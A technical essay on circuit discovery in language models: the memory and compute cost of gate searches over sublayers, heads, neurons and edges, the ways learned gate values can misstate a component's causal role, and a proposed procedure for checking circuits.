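In a 7-billion-parameter model, gates on sublayers, attention heads and single neurons all take about the same memory and compute to train, because nearly all of it goes into running the frozen model. Any of the three can be trained on one GPU. Edge gates need more than twice the memory and compute. For anything smaller than a whole sublayer, testing the result thoroughly can take longer than learning the gates.

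### Counting the gates

Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2023, is a simple example because each of its attention heads has its own keys and values. It has 32 layers with 32 heads each, a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, and 11,008 neurons in each MLP block.

| Gates on | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Sublayers | 32 × 2 | 64 |
| Attention heads | 32 × 32 | 1,024 |
| MLP neurons | 32 × 11,008 | 352,256 |
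| Edges | formula below | 1,592,881 |

To count the edges, take a model with $L$ layers, numbered from 0, and $H$ heads per layer. Each head has three inputs (for its queries, keys and values), each MLP block has one, and so does the final step that computes the logits. An input to a head in layer $\ell$ has an edge from the token embedding and from the $H+1$ components of each earlier layer, which makes $1+\ell(H+1)$ edges. The MLP block also receives the outputs of the heads in its own layer, so its input has $(\ell+1)(H+1)$ edges. The final step has an edge from everything. The total is

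$$E = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}\Big[3H\big(1+\ell(H+1)\big) + (\ell+1)(H+1)\Big] + 1 + L(H+1)$$

For Llama-2-7B the three parts are 1,574,400, 17,424 and 1,057, so nearly 99 per cent of the edges end at a query, key or value input. For GPT-2 Small, with 12 layers and 12 heads, the formula gives 31,320 + 1,014 + 157 = 32,491, close to Conmy and colleagues' figure of about 32,000. For CodeLlama-13B it gives 3,877,661, while Bhaskar and colleagues report 3,872,820. The difference of 4,841 equals the number of inputs in that model, so they apparently left out the edges from the token embedding.

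The number of edges also depends on the architecture. Llama-3.1-8B has the same number of layers and heads, but four heads share each set of keys and values. If each shared set counts as one input, the model has only 805,681 edges.

Giving every edge between single neurons its own gate is infeasible in Llama-2-7B, which has about 60 billion pairs of neurons in different layers, roughly nine times its number of weights. A search with one gate per edge therefore has to treat each attention head and MLP block as a single component.

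### Backpropagation through the frozen model

Llama-2-7B has 6.74 billion weights, which take up 13.5 GB at 16 bits each. Backpropagation also needs many of the activations from the forward pass, which take up roughly 1.5 to 2 GB for one sequence of 512 tokens if the attention code doesn't store the full table of attention weights. These amounts hardly depend on the number of gates, because the gradient passes back through the same layers whether there are 64 gates or 352,256. A search that gates only the upper half of the model can stop the backward pass halfway.

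Freezing the weights saves far more memory than the gates use. Training all the weights would require another 13.5 GB for their gradients and about 54 GB for the two running averages that the Adam optimizer keeps for each trained number. Freezing them also saves compute. In ordinary training, the backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass. Half of that goes to passing the gradient to earlier layers, and the other half, which a gate search skips, goes to computing the weights' own gradients.

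Storing a gate, its gradient and its two running averages at 32-bit precision takes 16 bytes. That comes to 16 kilobytes for all the head gates, 5.6 megabytes for the neuron gates and 25 megabytes for the edge gates.

Replacement values from a corrupted prompt require a second forward pass. Storing them takes at most 0.4 GB for head or neuron gates on a 512-token sequence. A KL loss also requires the full model's predictions, which take a third forward pass with every gate open. This pass can use the same copy of the weights, though Haider and colleagues load a second one. Two 16-bit copies of Llama-3.1-8B take up 32 GB, and their search still ran on a single GPU with 40 GB. Llama-3.1-8B has about 722,000 gates, counted the same way as the 55,500 in their GPT-2 search.

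By these figures, a search on Llama-2-7B would take roughly 27 minutes on a GPU that sustains 200 trillion operations per second. This assumes 3,000 steps, each with 32 prompts of 64 tokens, three forward passes and one backward pass. Nam and colleagues likewise report that head gates take minutes to fit even in models with billions of parameters, though they don't give the hardware or exact times. Their main experiments took 360 fits in all, which would be hard to run if each fit were slow.

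### Why edge gates cost more

In an ordinary forward pass, all the heads in a layer share one input vector, so Llama-2-7B has only 65 different inputs, one for each sublayer and one for the final step. With edge gates, each of the 3,105 inputs needs its own vector, and the search must store each of the 1,057 earlier outputs separately, for both the original and the corrupted prompt. The table gives approximate memory for one 512-token sequence.

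| | Head or neuron gates | Edge gates |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 13.5 GB | 13.5 GB |
| Ordinary activations | 1.5–2 GB | 1.5–2 GB |
| Separate component outputs | none | 4.4 GB |
| Outputs from the corrupted prompt | up to 0.4 GB | 4.4 GB |
| Separate inputs | none | 13.0 GB |
| Total | about 16 GB | about 37 GB |

Edge gates also increase compute. Each edge multiplies a vector of 4,096 numbers by its gate and adds the result to a sum, so all the edges together need about 6.5 billion multiply-adds per token, nearly as many as the model's own forward pass (about 6.6 billion). The edge sums take twice as much compute in the backward pass as in the forward pass, because the search computes gradients for both the component outputs and the gates. Excluding the extra runs for replacement values and the KL loss, a training step with edge gates takes about two and a half times the compute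 of a step with head gates.

The 37 GB is a minimum for a single sequence, and the memory for everything except the weights grows with the number of tokens in a batch. A batch of 32 prompts with 64 tokens each has four times as many tokens as that sequence and would need about 107 GB, too much for one 80 GB GPU without further memory reductions.

Real implementations can use much more. Haider and colleagues compared the peak memory and running time of four methods, apparently on GPT-2 Small.

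| Method | Peak memory | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Gates on blocks, heads and neurons | 6.3 GB | 350 seconds |
| DiscoGP (connections and weights) | 17.6 GB | 2,926 seconds |
| Edge Pruning | 33.4 GB | 2,756 seconds |
| First-order edge scores | 72.8 GB | 21 seconds |

If the Edge Pruning run used its usual batch of 32 prompts with 64 tokens each, the separate inputs and outputs take up only about 5 GB at 32-bit precision. The rest of the memory use must come from other intermediate results and the way the software handles memory.

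The comparison is unfair to first-order scores, which used so much memory because the test loaded the whole dataset as one batch. The scores are averages over prompts, so smaller batches would give the same result with less memory. The times may not be comparable either. Those for first-order scores and Edge Pruning match to the second the times that Bhaskar and colleagues measured on an H100, an 80 GB Nvidia GPU, so they were probably copied from those results.

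### Edge Pruning on a 13-billion-parameter model

Bhaskar and colleagues showed that edge gates can work in a model larger than 7 billion parameters. They applied Edge Pruning to the instruction-tuned version of CodeLlama-13B, using 32 H100 GPUs and 600 GB of CPU memory. Each run took about 35 hours, or 1,120 GPU-hours.

The task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". The dataset had 3,840 prompts for training, 767 for validation and 3,070 for testing. In one run the prompt contained a written instruction, and in the other it contained three solved examples. Both runs took 6,000 steps on prompts of at most 72 tokens, with a batch size of 1, presumably per GPU.

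| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| Found with instruction | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Found with examples | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

Each circuit uses less than 0.04 per cent of the edges and comes within 3 percentage points of the full model's accuracy on its own type of prompt. The circuit found with the instruction gives the same answer as the full model on 90 per cent of prompts, and the one found with examples does so on 91.25 per cent. Guessing would be right about half the time.

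This experiment probably used far more hardware than edge gates require. For one 64-token prompt, the separate inputs and outputs take about 5 GB, and the model's weights take 26 GB. Even if the software needed several times the minimum memory, as it seems to in GPT-2, one 80 GB GPU might be enough for a batch of one. The arithmetic in each step should take about a tenth of a second per GPU, but the runs averaged 21 seconds per step. Most of that time probably went into moving data, since the weights were split across 32 GPUs and each GPU had to fetch them from the others.

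The circuits are also hard to interpret at this size. Bhaskar and colleagues traced only a small part of one circuit. In that part, a head in layer 8 attends from "and" or "or" to the token before it, and a head in layer 10 uses that head's output when it attends from the second operand back to the operator. They conjecture that this pair of heads computes the value of the expression, but did not test this by intervening on them.

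### Gates between tokens

An attention head also has a connection from each token to every earlier one. For a 512-token sequence, a model with 1,024 heads has about 134 million such connections. They differ from one text to the next, so learning a fixed gate for each would make no sense. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore compute the gates from the text itself. The gate between tokens $i$ and $j$ is open with probability

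$$P(A_{ij}=1) = \sigma(q_i^\top k_j)$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the head's query and key vectors. The gate multiplies the ordinary attention weight. Adding up the probabilities gives the expected number of open connections, which training lowers for as long as the prediction loss stays below a set limit. If the loss exceeds the limit, the pressure to close connections eases automatically.

In OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, only 0.44 per cent of the connections stayed open, leaving each token with roughly one or two per head. The loss rose from 2.24 to 2.287, raising perplexity by about 5 per cent. The sparse models also had smaller circuits on the tasks that Draye and colleagues tested in GPT-2 and OLMo. Explaining 90 per cent of the logit difference took 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads than in the original models, and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. However, when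 they ranked heads by their average importance over a task, the sparse GPT-2 needed more heads than the original to compare years.

This is evidence about retrained models, because the method changes the weights while it learns which connections to close. It trains low-rank adapters in OLMo and all the weights in GPT-2. It also takes as much compute as a substantial training run. OLMo trained for 400,000 steps of at least 16 sequences with 512 tokens each, or 3.3 billion tokens, about 500 times as many as in the 27-minute gate search above. Draye and colleagues used eight H100s for OLMo and report a total training time of roughly 14 days, but they don't make clear whether this is for each model or both together.

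### Reducing the cost

Gradient checkpointing saves memory by storing only the input to each layer and recomputing the other activations during the backward pass. For a 512-token sequence in Llama-2-7B, this reduces the stored activations from 1.5–2 GB to 0.13 GB, but it requires about one extra forward pass. Checkpointing saves more memory with edge gates, because the separate inputs are only needed for one layer at a time and take up 0.4 GB instead of 13 GB. The separate outputs still have to stay in memory because every later layer uses them.

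Lowering the precision to 8 bits per weight shrinks Llama-2-7B to 6.7 GB, but the gate values then apply to a slightly different model. The gates should stay at 32 bits. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, numbers just below 1 are about 0.004 apart, so rounding would erase an update of 0.0002 to an open gate.

A coarse-to-fine search first closes whole heads and MLP blocks, then learns gates for the edges among those that remain. When Haider and colleagues did this on the names task in GPT-2, the first stage needed 6.3 GB of memory and the edge stage needed 1.3 GB more. The memory reduction should be even more useful in a larger model. Their names circuit in Llama-3.1-8B keeps about 92 heads and 23 MLP blocks, which have 300 inputs in total if each head has its own queries, keys and values. Storing those inputs for 512 tokens takes 1.3 GB, compared with 13 GB for the full model's inputs,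 and at most 35,000 edges need gates. However, the first stage may close a head whose helpful and harmful connections cancel, even though edge gates could have separated them.

Bhaskar and colleagues suggest using first-order scores to preselect edges before Edge Pruning. This reduces the number of gates but may hardly reduce memory use. Keeping one per cent of the edges in Llama-2-7B still leaves about five per input, and if they are spread evenly, every input still needs its own vector. Preselection saves much more memory if it removes all the gates from many inputs.

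Some recent methods avoid edge gates. One is CircuitLasso, introduced in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026). It runs the model once on a set of prompts, stores the activations and fits a sparse linear regression that predicts the activations of later components from those of earlier ones. The non-zero coefficients become the edges of the circuit. CircuitLasso needs no backward pass through the language model.

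The regression is meant for sparse autoencoder features, which a separate network extracts by rewriting an activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. With 32,768 features in each of 32 layers, gating just the edges between neighbouring layers would require 33 billion gates, and training them would take more than 500 GB of memory. The regression also has a coefficient for every pair of features, but it can handle one pair of layers at a time without running the language model again.

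On 17 tasks in small transformers with known circuits, CircuitLasso made 3.16 errors per circuit on average and took 16 seconds, while integrated gradients made 2.98 errors and took 49 seconds. On Gemma-2-9B, Yin and colleagues report that CircuitLasso took 107 seconds and an intervention-based method took 908, but that test only selected features from one layer to remove gender bias from a classifier.

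The method is fast because it doesn't intervene on the model during the search. A regression finds components that vary together, which doesn't show that one affects the other. In GPT-2, for example, it linked a feature for hunger and thirst to a later one for words ending in "-self", a link Yin and colleagues consider spurious. They have not compared their method with learned gates, so it may be most useful for making a shortlist of components to test by ablation.

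### Checking the result

Testing a single component exactly takes one ablation, and testing for interactions takes one ablation for every pair of components. The table assumes one second per ablation, which is about right for 200 prompts of 64 tokens at the speed used earlier.

| Gates on | Single components | Time | Pairs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sublayers | 64 | 1 minute | 2,016 | 34 minutes |
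| Attention heads | 1,024 | 17 minutes | 523,776 | 6 days |
| MLP neurons | 352,256 | 4 days | 62 billion | 2,000 years |
| Edges | 1,592,881 | 18 days | 1.3 trillion | 40,000 years |

A researcher can test every pair of sublayers in an afternoon. Testing every pair of heads would take six days on one GPU, or less than a day on eight. Starting each run from the stored residual stream just below the ablated component would roughly halve these times. For neurons and edges, even testing them one at a time takes days, and testing all pairs is infeasible.

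Searches that ablate edges one at a time have the same problem. Conmy and colleagues' algorithm took 5.2 hours on GPT-2 Small with 200 prompts. Llama-2-7B has 49 times as many edges and 54 times as many weights. If the time grew in proportion to both, the search would take more than a year and a half on one GPU.

Testing only pairs of components that a search keeps is much faster. The 92 heads in the Llama-3.1-8B names circuit form 4,186 pairs, which would take 70 minutes to test. But this misses interactions with heads whose gates the search closed, including any heads that could replace one in the circuit.

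### More gates need more data and more runs

With more gates, it becomes more likely that some useless component looks important by chance. Suppose a search estimates the effects of $n$ useless components from $N$ prompts, and each effect varies between prompts with standard deviation $s$. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the largest false effect is about

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{N}}\sqrt{2\ln n}$$

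The number of prompts needed to keep this below a fixed size is proportional to $\ln n$. Going from 1,024 heads to 1,592,881 edges only doubles the number of prompts, which fits the logarithmic growth that Zhang and colleagues prove for their neuron shortlist.

Smaller components usually also have smaller effects, which matters more. Suppose a head-sized effect is divided evenly among 100 neurons whose effects vary independently from prompt to prompt. Each neuron has a hundredth of the effect but a tenth of the standard deviation, so measuring its effect with the same relative accuracy takes 100 times as many prompts.

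Many tasks don't have much data. In Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, the names task has 40,000 prompts, but the simple multiple-choice task has only 260, including those reserved for testing. A search over Llama-2-7B's neurons would have more than 1,300 gates for each of those 260 prompts.

Testing on new prompts can show that a circuit works, but not that it is the only one that does. Specifying which 1,041 of CodeLlama-13B's 3.87 million edges belong to a circuit takes about 14,000 bits. The search used 3,840 training prompts whose correct answers were True or False, so the answers provide at most 3,840 bits. Matching the full model's probabilities provides more information, but many circuits may still fit the data about equally well.

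The compute that edge gates require matters most when runs must be repeated to measure how much the choice of circuit varies. The two CodeLlama circuits share 35 per cent of the edges that appear in either one. In GPT-2, circuits from different random starting points on the same task usually shared 50 to 70 per cent. The lower overlap in CodeLlama could reflect a difference between following an instruction and learning from examples, but Bhaskar and colleagues report only one run for each type of prompt, so we don't know how much two runs on the same prompts would differ.

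More prompts won't necessarily make the selection stable. The head gates that Nam and colleagues fitted varied widely between seeds even though each model had at most 1,024 gates, probably because different sets of heads can do the same task. Running ten seeds is practical when each fit takes minutes, but ten runs of Edge Pruning on CodeLlama-13B would take 11,200 GPU-hours, more than twice the 5,000 that Bhaskar and colleagues estimate for their entire study.

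## When does a gate value misstate a component's causal role?

A learned gate value shows how much a component matters in the gated model, where many other components are closed and replacement values stand in for their outputs. The same component may have a different role in the intact model. The replacement values may themselves disrupt the model, later components may compensate for the closed ones, and several different sets of gates may work equally well. A search can also find a combination of components that reproduces the behaviour in a way the intact model doesn't use.

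### Replacement values that do damage

Zeros can push a model into unfamiliar states, so a search that uses them may keep a component whose removal disrupts the model, even if the component has little to do with the task. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues ran each search once with values from corrupted prompts and once with zeros, then compared the resulting circuits with reference circuits. Earlier researchers had worked out the reference circuits for three of the tasks by hand. The other two tasks used the small transformers compiled from programs, whose circuits are known exactly.

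The learned gates in this experiment were on components, and an edge counted as kept if the gates at both ends were open. The score is the area under a curve (AUC) that plots the share of the reference circuit's edges that a search recovers against the share of other edges it wrongly keeps. A perfect search scores 1, and a random ordering scores about 0.5.

| Task | Learned gates, corrupted values | Learned gates, zeros | ACDC, corrupted values | ACDC, zeros |
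|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.823 | 0.486 | 0.869 | 0.539 |
| Years | 0.806 | 0.163 | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| Python documentation | 0.937 | 0.428 | 0.982 | 0.906 |
| Compiled model, proportions | 0.525 | 0.829 | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| Compiled model, reversing a list | 0.193 | 0.801 | 0.200 | 1.000 |

With zeros, the learned gates recovered the names circuit no better than a random ordering. In the compiled models, zeros worked better than activations from a corrupted prompt for both methods. A corrupted prompt can only reveal components whose output differs between the two prompts, so Conmy and colleagues had to scramble the position information in the compiled models' corrupted prompts to keep the search from missing every component that depends only on position. Zero is probably also a more natural "no information" value in a compiled model, where each variable has its own part of the residual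 stream.

The lowest scores in the table may look worse than they are. Conmy and colleagues drew the curve pessimistically between the circuit sizes they tested, so 0.163 doesn't necessarily mean the search did worse than chance. The hand-built names circuit also isn't a neutral standard. Its discoverers used average values from altered prompts as replacements, so a search that uses values from corrupted prompts is more likely to agree with it.

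However, in a test without a reference circuit, on completing repeated sequences in a two-layer model, searches with zeros found circuits whose predictions were generally closer to the full model's. Conmy and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest that zeros may disable components that work against the task.

### Learning the replacement value

Optimal ablation, the method of Li and Janson, replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage:

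$$b^* = \arg\min_b\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{KL}\big(p_{\text{full}}(x)\,\|\,p_b(x)\big)\big]$$

Here $p_b(x)$ is the model's prediction on input $x$ when $b$ replaces the component's output. Gradient descent finds $b^*$, usually starting from the mean.

Li and Janson illustrate the idea with a model that has two possible inputs and uses one component to tell them apart. If the replacement value makes the model give each answer a probability of 0.5, the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the replacement value comes from the other input, the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0, and the loss is infinite. Both replacements remove the same information, so the difference in loss comes entirely from the false information that the second one adds.

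No replacement value chosen independently of the input has a lower average loss than $b^*$. This includes random values, because at least one value that a random replacement can take must do at least as well as its average. Any damage from zero, mean or resample ablation beyond that from $b^*$ is therefore spoofing, not a loss of information.

In practice, replacing a component's output with zeros, resampled values or means does a lot of extra damage. Li and Janson measured the loss from ablating each head and MLP block of GPT-2 Small on the names task. For the median component, the loss with optimal ablation, which uses a learned constant, was 11 per cent of the loss with zeros, 18 per cent of the loss with resampling and 33 per cent of the loss with means. It was 89 per cent of the loss with values from corrupted prompts, so a well-made corrupted prompt does almost as well as a learned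 constant for single components.

The difference grows when many edges are closed at once. Li and Janson trained edge gates and replacement constants together on the names task. For circuits of 1,000 edges, learned constants gave a KL divergence from the full model that was 32 per cent lower than with values from corrupted prompts, 62 per cent lower than with means and 88 per cent lower than with resampling.

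The replacement value can also change where a behaviour appears to be located. Li and Janson tested GPT-2 XL on prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". They altered the subject's token vectors, then restored the original output of five neighbouring attention blocks at the last token. When they added random noise to the subject's vectors, which hides the subject only partly, the best group of blocks recovered 20.2 per cent of the right answer's lost probability, and groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 7.0 per cent on average. When they replaced the vectors with a learned constant, the figures were 42.6 and 1.7 per cent, so the effect was concentrated in fewer layers.

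The main objection is that a learned constant may actively help the model. The constant is the same for every prompt, so it can't supply the name that answers a particular one, but it can supply information that all the prompts share, such as the fact that the next word should be a name. A component that normally supplies this information will look unimportant because the constant can supply it instead. Mean ablation has the same weakness when the mean comes from prompts for a single task.

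The constants also give the search a lot of freedom. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads with 64 output channels each and 12 MLP blocks with 768 output coordinates each, so one constant per component adds at least 18,432 learned numbers to the 32,000 or so gates. Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation may bring out mechanisms that the model didn't use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because keeping many dormant mechanisms would be wasteful. But GPT-2 has backup heads for the names task that become more active when other heads fail.

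Li and Janson's comparison with hand-built circuits can support either view. With learned constants, the best circuits of the same size had a KL divergence only 29 per cent below the hand-built circuit's on the names task and 42 per cent below it on the years task. With the other replacement values, circuits smaller than the hand-built ones still did 70 to 85 per cent better. Li and Janson conclude that the hand-built circuits contain the right parts and that the other replacement values made them score badly. But if the constants can compensate for missing parts, they would also narrow the gap between a good circuit and a mediocre one. Learning constants for random circuits of the same size would help to settle this, because those circuits should still do badly if the constants compensate for little.

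### Self-repair

When a researcher ablates one layer of a language model, later layers can partly restore the lost effect. McGrath and others named this self-repair the Hydra effect in 2023. It makes a component look less important than it is, because the measured effect of an ablation is the component's lost contribution minus what later layers restore.

Suppose a primary head adds 2 to the score. A backup head adds nothing while the primary is working, and 1.6 if the primary is closed:

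$$m = 2g_P + 1.6\,(1 - g_P)\,g_B$$

Closing only the primary head lowers the score from 2 to 1.6, so its effect seems to be 0.4. A gate search with a sparsity penalty will close the backup head, which adds nothing while the primary is open. Closing the primary would then lower the score by 2, so its gate stays open. The search correctly identifies the head that normally performs the task. But its open gate doesn't mean the intact model would fail without it, since the model would keep 80 per cent of the score.

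In the names task, GPT-2 Small's "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output, and a group of backup heads takes over when they fail. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) ablated each group separately with values from altered prompts. The effect was 0.74 for the backups and only 0.14 for the name movers, so ranking the groups by effect would put the backups above the heads that normally copy the name.

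Their solution is to hold some of the later components at their original values during the ablation, so that these components can't respond to it. They call the fixed components witnesses, a term from the philosophy of causation. For a set of ablated components $M$ and witnesses $W$, the effect is

$$Y(M \text{ intact},\, W \text{ fixed}) - Y(M \text{ ablated},\, W \text{ fixed})$$

where $Y$ is the score. In the example above, fixing the backup at its original contribution of zero gives the primary its full effect of 2. In GPT-2, the primaries' effect rose to 1.16 with witnesses, while the backups' fell to 0.60.

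Fixing later components also blocks ordinary effects that pass through them. If a head influences the answer only through one later head, fixing the later head reduces the earlier head's effect to zero. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore average over many random choices of witnesses, so the result depends partly on how many components they fix.

Testing every set of heads is impossible, so a search method called JuntaLearner learns a number for each head. At each step, it adds random noise to these numbers and selects the $k$ heads with the highest results. It then ablates those heads together, holds a random share of the later heads fixed and measures how far the score falls. The straight-through estimator raises the numbers of heads whose joint removal does the most damage. The set size $k$ starts large, so that a primary head and its backup can both be in the set, and shrinks during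 training. Unlike most gate searches, which look for a small set that is enough to preserve a behaviour, JuntaLearner looks for a small set whose removal destroys it.

On five tasks in GPT-2 Small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, JuntaLearner did better than gradient scores and Matryoshka attribution in two tests. The first measures how much removing the circuit harms the task, and the second subtracts from this the average harm to the model's other tasks. JuntaLearner was trained to maximise almost the same quantity that the first test measures, so it had an advantage over methods trained to find sufficient circuits. It did at least as well as exact ablation of one head at a time, which also measures the effect of removal.

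The benefit of witnesses varies between models and was largest in Qwen3. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that ablating several heads together already exposes some backups, since an ablated backup can't compensate for the other heads.

### Redundant edges and edges that need each other

A gate search that starts from the intact model tends to keep only one of several redundant edges. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour contains every AND edge, every additive edge and one edge from each OR relation. The smallest set whose removal destroys the behaviour contains every OR edge, every additive edge and one edge from each AND relation. An OR edge can therefore have a closed gate and still be active in the intact model. The starting values of learned gates influence which OR edge survives.

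Chen and colleagues avoid this by training the gates on two objectives at once. In one run, the circuit's edges carry their original values and all other edges carry values from the corrupted prompt, and the prediction should match the model's prediction on the original prompt. The other run swaps these values, and the prediction should match the model's prediction on the corrupted prompt. If the circuit contains only one of two OR edges, the other still carries its original value in the swapped run and preserves the original behaviour, so the search has to include both.

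They tested this on GPT-2 Small with three tasks and three search methods, including Edge Pruning. At equal numbers of edges, removing a circuit found with both objectives did more damage than removing one found with the usual objective alone. The two kinds of circuit reproduced the behaviour about equally well, so the usual sufficiency test would not have revealed the missing edges.

Redundancy explains some of the variation between runs. Chen and colleagues used each method to produce 30 circuits from different random seeds, then counted the edges on which pairs of circuits differed. For Edge Pruning circuits of 1,000 edges on the names task, pairs differed on an average of about 90 more edges with the usual objective alone than with both objectives. If such circuits overlap as much as those of Bhaskar and colleagues, two of them would differ on roughly 350 to 670 edges, so adding the second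 objective would remove between an eighth and a quarter of the variation.

Sorting edges into the three types is less certain. The method compares a circuit from the usual objective with one from the swapped objective. If one circuit is larger, some additive edges will appear only in that circuit and get the wrong label. Chen and colleagues therefore give both circuits the same number of edges, but this produces equal numbers of AND and OR labels, and a model need not have equal numbers of AND and OR edges.

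A further test supports the labels. Removing a second OR edge into the same component did much more damage than removing the first, while for AND edges the first removal did nearly all the damage. On the names task, almost all the OR edges into a given component came from heads with the same known function, as one would expect of backups. AND edges usually came from heads with different functions.

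### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

If two searches return different circuits, the model may have two mechanisms, or the searches may have found different parts of the same one. Makou and colleagues investigated this with a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", later sees "A B C", and should continue with "D". They sorted the vocabulary into four bands by token frequency in the training data and built a set of prompts from each band, plus a control set from all frequencies. They ran ACDC three times on each of the five sets in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

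The circuits contained different edges for different bands and were consistently larger for rare tokens, which made them look specialised. But edges found only in one band's circuits also helped the model copy tokens from other bands. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands were enough for at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. When Makou and colleagues swapped internal activations between prompts from different bands, the model could use them interchangeably.

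This could also have happened if the tests could not detect different mechanisms. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue in the prompt. Under one rule the model copies from the prompt, and under the other it ignores the prompt and gives a memorised answer. In six of these models, direct ablation confirmed that the rules rely on different components, and the same tests found different circuits and different functions.

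For these models, different circuits are weak evidence of different mechanisms. The study could reliably detect a circuit's accuracy advantage on its own band only if the advantage was at least 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model, so it could have missed smaller differences. It also didn't test for specialisation at particular token positions or inside components. ACDC removes edges one at a time, so the result may not apply to learned gates.

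The shared core matters to the argument because a model with two complete and separate copying mechanisms could also produce circuits that work on every band, but those circuits would have no sufficient core in common. The same test would help with causal head gating, where different seeds often select different heads. If the heads that most seeds select are enough for the task, the rest of the variation is probably unimportant. Otherwise, the model may have several ways of doing the task.

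Evaluation can hide these differences too. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component with an edge in the circuit, which adds many edges the search didn't select. Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges.

### Combinations that work for the wrong reason

A gate search adjusts all its gates together until the output is right, so it can find a combination that the intact model never uses. It can even produce part of a behaviour that the model doesn't have. Conmy and colleagues tested for this by shuffling some of a trained model's weights within each layer, which destroyed its ability to complete repeated sequences, and then searching the shuffled model for a circuit that matched the original model's predictions. All the methods did much worse than on the trained model. But learned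 gates that replaced activations with zeros still brought the predictions closer to the original's, and learned gates that replaced them with corrupted values did so to some extent.

A circuit can also produce the right output for the wrong reason when the effects of omitted components cancel. Suppose a search leaves out two components, one that raises the score by 3 and one that lowers it by 3. Closing both doesn't change the score, so the remaining circuit passes the usual test. Yet each component has a large effect on the intact model's answer, which closing only one of them would reveal.

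A stricter test would catch this. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) require that every set of parts that includes the important ones is enough to reproduce the model's output. The unimportant parts can be intact, removed or partly removed in any combination. In terms of gates, if $S$ is the set of important components,

$$L(g) \approx L(1, \ldots, 1) \quad \text{whenever } g_i = 1 \text{ for every } i \text{ in } S$$

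and every other gate has any value between 0 and 1. The usual test checks only one of these settings, the one with all the other gates at 0.

Researchers can't check every setting, so the result depends on which ones they try. Suppose a circuit leaves out 100 components with additive effects, of which 50 each raise the score by 0.1 and 50 each lower it by the same amount. Closing all of them changes nothing. Closing each with a probability of one half typically changes the score by about 0.5, because the effects mostly cancel. Closing only the 50 that raise the score lowers it by 5. Random settings would almost never come close to this worst case, but a search that maximises the damage would find it easily.

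Bushnaq and colleagues' adversarial parameter decomposition builds on an earlier method that used random partial removals, but chooses the removals that do the most harm. They applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It gates pieces of the weight matrices, each the product of two vectors, rather than heads or neurons. Training shapes these pieces so that only a few matter on any one input and the model's output changes little even under harmful removals of the others.

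Heads and neurons had no such training, so a circuit made of them may fail the stricter test even if it is a fairly good description. Bushnaq and colleagues found that a single piece in the attention layers was typically spread over several heads. No setting of the head gates can isolate a computation divided in this way. The most harmful setting may also create internal states that never occur in normal use, in which case the failure comes from the replacement values rather than from a missing component.

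The test also doesn't detect redundancy. If either of two components is enough for a behaviour, a circuit with only one of them passes, because closing the other's gate makes no difference while the first gate is open. A researcher has to remove the circuit itself to find the second component.

### A checking procedure

The following checks cover all these failures. They apply to gates on sublayers, heads, neurons and edges.

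1. Round every gate to 0 or 1, and record the loss before and after. A large increase means that the search relied on half-open gates.
2. On prompts that the search did not use, close everything outside the circuit and compare the predictions with the full model's. Use the KL divergence as well as the task score. For an edge circuit, keep only the selected edges.
3. Repeat step 2 with at least 20 random sets that have the same number of heads and MLP blocks in each layer as the circuit. If the circuit were no better than a random set, it would beat all 20 only about 5 per cent of the time.
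4. Close the circuit and leave everything else open. Do the same with the random sets, and measure the damage to other tasks as well.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with a different replacement value, such as means instead of values from corrupted prompts. If the replacement values are learned, learn them for the random sets too.
6. Run the search again from about ten starting points. Test whether the components that most runs select are sufficient without the others.
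7. Keep the circuit open and vary the other gates, first at random and then by gradient ascent on the KL divergence.

Steps 2 and 4 are most informative together, because one tests whether the circuit is sufficient and the other whether the model needs it.

| Everything else closed | Circuit closed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour survives | Behaviour fails | The circuit is sufficient, and the model has no adequate backup |
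| Behaviour survives | Behaviour survives | Another set of components can also do the task |
| Behaviour fails | Behaviour fails | The circuit includes necessary parts but lacks others |
| Behaviour fails | Behaviour survives | The circuit is neither sufficient nor necessary |

If changing the replacement value moves a circuit to another row, the original result depended partly on that value. In the second row, rerunning the search with the first circuit's gates closed may find the other set of components.

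For head gates in a model the size of Llama-2-7B, the procedure takes less than a day on one GPU. Ten searches of 27 minutes each take four and a half hours. Testing the ten circuits and 20 random sets per circuit, with three replacement values and in both directions, requires 1,260 ablations, or about 21 minutes at one second each. Measuring the damage to other tasks adds a similar amount of time per task. Gradient ascent in step 7 takes about as long as another gate search, so it may be worth running only on the final circuit.
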